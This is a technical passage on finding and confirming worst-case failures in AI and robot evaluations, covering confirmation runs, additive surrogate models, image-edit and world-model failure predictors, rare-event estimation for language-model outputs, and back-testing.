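A confirmation run measures the predicted worst case with new trials. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization*, a 2021 paper on planning clinical trials, recommends this kind of independent re-evaluation because the result that led the search to choose a design may still be too optimistic.

The evaluator should also rerun the worst tested input, because selection has probably inflated its original score. On the software-repair benchmark, the two extra runs would add $1,430 to the roughly $18,000 cost of 25 runs. A robot evaluation with ten one-minute trials per configuration would need about 20 more minutes.

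More trials may be needed to tell the two configurations apart. If both fail about half the time, the difference between their measured failure rates has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 20 new trials of each, and 5 points with 200.

If the predicted worst configuration, when run, is clearly worse than everything tested before it, the evaluator has found a real failure that the earlier tests missed and can report its measured score. A score close to the prediction suggests that the effects add up reasonably well at that configuration. A score much higher than predicted means that the changes make one another worse, and similar configurations may be worse still. With five factors at five levels each, 20 configurations differ from the predicted one in a single factor.

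If the two scores are about equal, the factors may have little effect, the worst tested input may already be close to the maximum, or only the harder of two changes may matter. A score well below the prediction could also come from the optimiser's curse, as in the example where no factor had any effect. The evaluator can report both configurations, since the evidence doesn't show which is worse.

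If the predicted configuration turns out milder than the worst input already tested, the additive model's prediction was wrong. Either noise led the surrogate to the wrong level of some factor, or an interaction between factors changed which level is worst. The evaluator then reports the worst tested input with its new score and adds the result to the surrogate's data. A third, untested configuration may still be worse than both.

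The run may also return no valid score. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 4,009 of 6,629 requested wing simulations gave no valid score, partly because the searches proposed unusual shapes. In an AI evaluation, the predicted worst case may combine changes that make the task impossible, such as blocking a container and shortening the robot's reach. Before counting the result as a failure of the system, the evaluator should check that a person or another system could complete the task.

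Even if a run confirms the predicted worst-case score, another configuration may be worse. In the earlier example with a single odd configuration among 1,024, a confirmation run with all ten factors on returns exactly the predicted score of 2, but doesn't reveal the configuration that scores 3. If the evaluator adds 59 random runs and all of them score below the confirmed configuration, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of configurations are worse.

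### Predicting robot failures from edited images

Some methods predict untested behaviour without assuming that effects add up. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, estimate how a robot policy would perform under a changed condition without running the robot in it. Their system, RoboART, works in four steps:

1. An image-editing model changes photographs from the robot's cameras, for example by making the lighting blue or adding a person near the table.
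2. A second model checks whether each edit matches the instruction.
3. The system measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image is from its representations of normal images.
4. It flags images beyond a certain distance as anomalies, and predicts that the policy will fail as often as it flags images.

The system sets the distance threshold so that the share of normal images it flags matches the policy's failure rate under normal conditions. Majumdar and colleagues compared the system's predictions with more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions, using two grasping policies that normally succeeded about 65% of the time. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7 (1 is a perfect ranking). Some of the error comes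 from noise in the measured rates, because each condition had only about 20 trials.

RoboART mainly predicts how bad a given condition is, which is the second of the three questions. It can also rank the conditions on a list, but Majumdar and colleagues tested only single changes. An edited image could show two changes at once, so the method could in principle predict combinations. More trials would show whether it captures their interactions. It can't detect changes that are invisible in an image, such as a heavier object, and the edits that change the lighting don't change the shadows.

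### Predicting agent failures with a world model

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for starting conditions that make a trained agent fail. The paper tests agents that park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright and drive around a track. Earlier surrogates for such agents predict success or failure directly from the starting conditions. DreamTest instead learns a world model, a neural network that predicts step by step how the agent and its surroundings will behave. It uses the model to simulate several complete attempts from the same starting conditions and combines their predicted outcomes into a failure score.

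Each method proposed 50 configurations, which the researchers ran in the original simulator. The table shows how many of the 50 produced failures that were not in the agent's training records, averaged over ten repetitions. Each surrogate's result is for its best search method.

| Agent | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | under 1 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | at most 4 |
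| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | under 1 |

The advantage over the best other surrogate was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. The simulated attempts helped most with driving. Predicting failures from only the model's summary of the starting conditions cut its accuracy at ranking failures by more than half for driving but barely changed it for the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

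DreamTest addresses a version of the first question by predicting where failures are, but it doesn't identify the worst one because each test only passes or fails. Its scores are useful only for ranking because the researchers trained it on an artificially high share of failures. Unlike an additive surrogate fitted to 25 runs, it requires detailed records of the agent's training, which covered 5,099 to 12,000 attempts in these tests.

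The experiments also show why a recorded failure needs a confirmation run. When the researchers repeated recorded training attempts with the finished agents, about 60% of the parking and humanoid failures turned into successes, partly because the agents had improved since then. But almost as many humanoid attempts changed from success to failure, which suggests that chance also had a large effect.

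Finding many failures is also a different goal from finding the worst one. The search method in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) favored varied test conditions as well as likely failures. On versions of the same three agents, it found up to 83% more distinct types of failure in driving and 40% more in parking than an earlier method that favored only likely failures. Someone repairing an agent may prefer a varied set of failures to a single extreme one.

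### Estimating how often extreme behaviour occurs

RARETRAP estimates the probability that a language model's behaviour exceeds a chosen severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to study extremely long or repetitive responses. The method uses a small language model's representations of word fragments to turn lists of random numbers into prompts, which gives the evaluator a distribution of prompts to sample from.

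The search starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It makes random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, keeps the changes whose responses are at least as severe as the new threshold, and repeats the process with higher thresholds. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts produced at least 878 tokens, a tenth of those at least 1,719, and a tenth of those at least 8,118. About a third of that last group reached 20,000. Multiplying these shares gives

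0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one such response on average.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two proprietary ones, using between 200 and 3,700 evaluations for each estimate. They compared RARETRAP with direct random sampling in four settings, and in each one the average of five RARETRAP estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

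These probabilities apply to the generated prompts, not to ordinary use. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

RARETRAP answers a weaker version of the third question, because it can estimate how much of a distribution lies beyond a threshold. An evaluator could set that threshold at the confirmed worst score and estimate what share of inputs is worse, but this can't show that no worse input exists. In a grid of 3,125 equally likely configurations, a single worse one would be a share of 0.00032, close to the smallest probabilities that Eshra and colleagues estimated.

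### Back-testing the additive choice

None of these methods shows whether an additive surrogate finds worse inputs than ordinary testing does. A back-test can show this for an evaluation whose full grid has already been run:

1. Fix the factors, the link function and the fitting method without looking at the results.
2. Reveal n randomly chosen configurations and hide the rest.
3. Fit the additive surrogate to the revealed scores, and note its predicted worst case and the worst tested input.
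4. Look up the true scores of both.
5. Repeat with, say, 1,000 random subsets. Compare the average true scores and how often each choice is worse.

For a fair comparison, the simpler method should get n + 1 runs if the additive surrogate gets n runs and a confirmation run.

The robot arm with three yes/no factors is a small example of this. Its eight configurations split into two balanced halves, so the back-test reveals each half in turn. The table gives the average true failure rate of the configuration each method reports, first for the additive version of the robot and then for the version with c = −30.

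| Method | Runs | Effects add up | Interaction changes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tested input | 4 | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Additive choice, unconfirmed | 4 | 65% | 32.5% |
| Worst tested input after one more random run | 5 | 63.1% | 43.1% |
| Worse of the additive choice and the worst tested input | 5 | 65% | 42.5% |
| True worst case | 8 | 65% | 45% |

Without a confirmation run, the additive choice gains 2.5 points when effects are additive but loses 10 when they aren't. With a confirmation run and equal budgets, the gain falls to 1.9 points and the loss to 0.6.

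Liao and colleagues came close to this design when they replayed their complete grid of real robot trials, but they scored the surrogates on accuracy over the whole grid, not on the worst configuration found. Butler and colleagues compared surrogates with pick-the-winner in their attention-head test, but they were searching for the best set of heads to keep, not the worst input.

Liao and colleagues' records could support the full back-test. An additive model would have 25 unknowns if it treated the two table coordinates as separate factors with 11 levels each and also included table height and camera position. Their budget of 100 trials would provide four trials per unknown.

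The result could be uninformative because many configurations may share the lowest score, 0. If a tenth of them do, 25 random runs will include at least one 93% of the time, and no surrogate can find a lower score. Ties are less likely in Liu and colleagues' mathematics results, because each score is an accuracy over many questions. An additive surrogate for their 36 configurations would have 12 unknowns, but typing errors consistently lower accuracy, which would make this an easy test.

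Noise affects the back-test too. If each configuration has only one noisy score, the highest score in the full grid is inflated, and a method can appear to succeed by finding a score that is high only by chance. With repeated trials, the evaluator can use some to fit the surrogate and choose a configuration, and keep the rest for the final comparison. Liao and colleagues treated their robot's noise as negligible, but their surrogates' errors levelled off above zero. They suggest that inconsistent grading or behaviour may be part of the reason.

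A thousand random subsets of one grid show precisely how well the additive model's choice of worst case works on that grid, but they all sample the same function. Its success on other systems depends on how their factors interact, so a general result would require complete grids for many policies, models and tasks.
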